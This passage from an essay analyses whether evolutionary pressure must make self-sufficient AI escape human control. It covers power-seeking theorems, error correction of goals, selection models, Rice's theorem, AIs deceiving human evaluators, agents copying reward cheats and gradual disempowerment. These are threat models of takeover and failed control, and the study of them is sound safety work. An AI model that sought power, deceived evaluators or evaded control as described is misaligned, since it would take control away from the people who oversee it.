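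Petillo treats the second theory as an extension of the first, with the added claim that the need to expand eventually overrides the AI's original goals. But the two theories conflict on whether those goals would last. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect a goal-directed system to protect its goals from change, since a system whose goals change will stop working toward its current ones. An AI that cared about people would therefore have a strong reason to look for drift in its own parts and remove it. So instrumental convergence would make a well-designed AI harder to corrupt, even though it makes a badly designed one more dangerous.

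Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) expressed part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a machine can go left, to one possible final outcome, or right, where it can choose between two. If the three outcomes differ in value, there are six ways to rank them, and in four of those the best outcome is on the right. If going left means being switched off and going right leaves 999 outcomes open, the machine does better by staying on under 99.9% of rankings.

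"Most goals favour power" therefore compares the number of goals that favour keeping options open with the number that don't. The comparison does not involve time. A machine whose best outcome is on the left has as much reason to go left after a thousand years as on the first day.

A claim about what happens over time would need the further assumption that the machine's goal keeps changing at random. If the machine ranked the three outcomes anew at random every year, the chance that all of the first ten rankings would favour going left is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such changes, and developers don't choose goals by ranking outcomes at random. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to systems that don't choose perfectly, but it still compares possible goals and doesn't address drift from one goal to another.

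### Can copying beat corruption?

Selection depends on variation that passes from one generation to the next. In the computer experiments of *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), populations without mutation mostly drifted, and their final state depended strongly on their starting state. With even small random changes between generations, selection began to support deceptive beliefs. So removing such changes before they can spread would be a good way to stop unwanted selection.

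Protecting stored information from random errors takes few resources. Suppose an AI keeps several copies of its goals, each in a file of a billion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping each day. Every night the AI compares the copies bit by bit and restores whatever the majority show. If the flips are independent, an error survives only if more than half of the copies have the same bit wrong on the same day. With five copies, that takes three flips, which can happen in ten ways, so the daily chance for each bit is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷.

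| Copies | Average time until an error survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 errors every day |
| 3 | 11 months |
| 5 | 270,000 years |
| 7 | 78 billion years |
| 9 | 20 quadrillion years |

Each extra pair of copies adds the same amount of storage but multiplies the wait for an error by hundreds of thousands or more. As with the hard drives, a fixed number of copies only postpones the error. But if the AI starts with seven copies and adds two every billion years, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the chance that an error ever survives is about 1.3%.

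The example depends on the copies failing separately. If there is also a one in a million chance each day of a faulty update that changes every copy in the same way, the average wait is about 2,700 years, no matter how many copies there are. The AI would need another defence against faulty updates, such as testing them on a few copies first.

The example also covers only accidental changes to a file. A learning system changes itself by design, and even a perfectly preserved goal can lead to new behaviour in new circumstances. Ellen answers such proposals by arguing that error correction works well for bits but gets harder at higher levels, where it is no longer clear what counts as an error. A majority vote on bits cannot determine whether a whole automated economy is behaving properly.

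### How good does correction have to be?

Correction doesn't have to be perfect to hold selection back. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the Price equation, which biologists use to separate the effect of selection from other changes between parents and offspring:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

Here z is any trait, f is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, z′ is the trait's expected value in an individual's offspring, and the average gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

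Let z be 1 for a machine component that favours its own growth and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of z is the share of growth-favouring components. Suppose these make up half the population and leave 1.1 copies for every copy the others leave. Selection alone would raise their share to 52.4% in one generation. If the control system finds and repairs 10% of the growth-favouring copies, the share falls to 47.1%.

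What happens after many generations depends on the repair rate:

- With no repair, the growth-favouring components take over completely.
- If the system repairs 5% of them each generation, they settle at 45% of the population.
- If it repairs 10%, they die out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1.

A control system can therefore miss nine out of ten bad components every generation and still succeed, as long as it removes them faster than they spread. This conflicts with Yen's summary, in which a single momentary pinhole in the barrier protecting living things from the machines is enough to destroy all the living things. One escape would be fatal only if the escaped machines could multiply faster than anything could remove them.

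Landry and Ellen reasonably reply that the repair rate may change. If the control system removes the components it can recognise, those it can't recognise are left to multiply. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in this way. A component that gains 10% a generation and escapes detection will take over, however well the system catches the others. The system then has to improve its detectors before the hidden components become too common, and the theory needs an argument that it must fail to do this in time.

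### What Rice's theorem rules out

One such argument relies on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out any algorithm that always correctly answers a given question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for every program.

The proof is short for a particular case. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P that has no access to the valve, one can write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so applying the checker to it would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

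The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as seL4. A checker can also be reliable if it is allowed to return "don't know". An engineer, or an AI, could then run only the programs that the checker has approved, which would exclude every unsafe program along with some safe ones.

Yen concedes that programs could identify some unsafe programs within an assumed physical setting. But Yen defines AGI as a machine with no limits on the decisions it makes, and concludes that nobody could restrict it to writing programs that a checker can handle. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition, but it doesn't apply to machines with such limits. A commenter similarly pointed out that there is no strong reason to build an AI without them.

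In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Omohundro propose building AI within such limits. They want researchers to work out what a neural network has learned, turn it into a form that people can reason about, and prove that the result is safe. No one yet knows whether researchers can do this for a very capable AI, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question.

### Effects that nobody modelled

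A proof about a program covers its effects on the world only as well as the proof describes the world. The proponents' strongest reply builds on this limit. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) argues that a control system works only through its sensors and computations, while evolution works through every physical interaction between the machines and their surroundings. Even if evolution is less intelligent than the control system, it could act through channels that the system doesn't monitor.

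Petillo uses the plough as an example of the problem. It produced more food, as its inventors wanted, but it also led to denser populations, social classes and large wars, which changed what people invented next. An AI that introduced a new technology everywhere would have to predict consequences like these, including their effects on itself. Petillo doubts that this is possible where small errors grow, as they do in predicting the paths of three bodies orbiting one another.

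This is a good reason to expect surprises. But surprises lead to the predicted disaster only if they repeatedly push in the same direction, and they do that only if the parts that cause them spread more as a result. One commenter on Petillo's summary compared AI with the Boeing airliner that lost a panel in flight in January 2024, after a series of small mistakes. Those mistakes did combine into a serious failure, but the fault did not lead airlines to order more of those planes, so selection did not favour it.

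A control system also doesn't have to predict a problem to correct it. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and responding, without a model of the weather. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could monitor the air, the water and people's health, and shut down whatever was harming them. Yen considers a version of this proposal but replies that an AI would have no reason to do it, since people would have nothing of value to offer in exchange. That changes the question from whether an AI could protect people to whether it would want to, which, as one of Yen's readers objected, is just the ordinary alignment problem.

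Monitoring can fail if nobody knows what to measure. Manufacturers sold CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, for about 40 years before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase them out. Faster or less reversible damage might have left no time to respond, so the example partly supports both sides.

People can't foresee all the effects of their actions either, but Petillo points out that they depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it, whereas self-sufficient machines would not. The AI's concern for living things would therefore have to come entirely from its goals.

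Other critics have suggested that an AI that cared about people would see the danger and shut itself down. Petillo thinks it might do this while still in a laboratory, but once it had spread around the world, a shutdown could favour the parts that are hardest to switch off.

### Selection while machines still need people

At present, machines depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so people strongly influence which systems multiply. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has therefore evolved to meet users' demands, not to survive and reproduce. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because users can be fooled. In Harris's model, people allocate computing power to AIs that design their own successors. If deceiving human evaluators brings an AI more resources than its real abilities alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests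 rewarding AIs for objective results instead of people's impressions.

Harris also found that reproductive success need not increase from one generation to the next, since an AI might design worse successors. It does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of unchanged copies. Even in a fairly simple model, then, evolution has no guaranteed direction without assumptions like these.

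Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asked when selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, each family of AI systems divides its activity between helping people and making more copies of itself. Helping costs a fraction c of the resources available for copying. In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits the whole family, and people may then restore some of its members. They restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other reward, selection favours a helpful share of

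p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

where a is the family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. (The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 100% if it gives more than 1.)

Suppose failures come in 2% of generations, helping carries a 10% penalty, and people never restore a selfish system by mistake. If the machines cannot restore themselves, selection favours a helpful share of 20%. That share falls to about 10% if they are a tenth as good at it as people, and to zero once they are about a fifth as good. Even if the machines cannot restore themselves, selection favours no help unless s, which measures people's judgement, is above about 86%.

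In this model, machines benefit from helping humans because they may need humans to restore them, and that benefit disappears once they can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao also found that even when selection favours some help, it may be too little for humanity to survive. Under their assumptions, however, machines that cannot restore themselves can't drive humanity to extinction, because they become more vulnerable as the human population shrinks. These results fit Landry and Ellen's view that self-sufficiency is the dangerous threshold. But they don't support Landry and Ellen's claim that control must fail beyond it, because Lo and Zhao did not model an AI that actively repairs its own goals.

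### Two arguments that claim only a tendency

Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more modest evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that perform badly. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may outcompete those that hold back, and the systems that spread may be those best at gaining influence, including by deception.

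Hendrycks concludes that this is likely, but not certain, to end badly. He proposes ways to resist it, such as designing AI systems with better motives, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. His argument doesn't assume self-sufficient machines or an unlimited future, and the competition he describes has already begun.

It is unclear how strong this tendency is, because AI development differs from biological evolution. *The Resource Frame* points out that training adjusts a system continuously, so even a poor intermediate version contributes information, whereas an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing. Developers can also copy a good idea from an unrelated system, while bats cannot inherit the wings of birds. Both differences give people more ways to steer the process, but they could also make a harmful trait spread much faster if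 it came with a useful one.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. The effects could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers might lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws might speed up the replacement of workers.

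In this account, people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Like Landry and Ellen, Kulveit and colleagues think institutions or machines that no longer depend on people will neglect them. But they treat this as a risk that people can measure and resist, for instance by tracking how much influence people still have and by strengthening democratic control. A government that taxes machines could still choose to serve its citizens, though it would be under less pressure to do so.

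Both arguments are easier to defend than substrate-needs convergence, because a single AI that stayed safe would not refute them. They also leave people with options other than never building AGI.

### What would decide between drift and correction?

A theorem could settle the matter in Landry and Ellen's favour. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked with them, proposed a simplified model that represents the AI and its control system as mathematical functions. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix their inputs. The more the AI mixes its inputs, the harder it should be for the control system to find an action that leads to a safe result. A proof of the missing premise would have to show that the resources needed for adequate control always grow to exceed those available. In the copying example, the resources needed grow very slowly.

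The proof would also have to apply to cautious AIs. A commenter on Petillo's summary pointed out that an AI could take on less than it is capable of and use the spare capacity for backups and safety. If the theorem held only for AIs that expand as fast as they can, it would be a warning about that design but wouldn't show that every lasting AI turns against human needs.

Researchers could also test the theory by letting a population of AI agents repair, retrain and copy themselves inside a closed computer system, and planting some that divert resources to their own copying. They could then measure how fast these variants spread, how fast the other agents remove them and, most importantly, how both rates change as the population grows and the variants get better at hiding. If removal stays ahead, correction is stable at least on that scale. If it falls further behind with every increase in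 size, the theory becomes more credible.

Counting the variants that reviewers catch would not be enough, because some agents in Vaid's study copied cheats that a reviewer had already caught.

Substrate-needs convergence also predicts the same outcome from any starting goals. Researchers could repeat the experiment with populations that begin with very different goals. If they all came to favour their own growth despite serious efforts at correction, that would be evidence of convergence, whereas it would count against convergence if they developed different goals or kept the ones they began with. A purely digital test would leave out the physical side effects that Ellen emphasises, so the best evidence would come from automated factories that make their own replacement parts, which no factory yet does without people.
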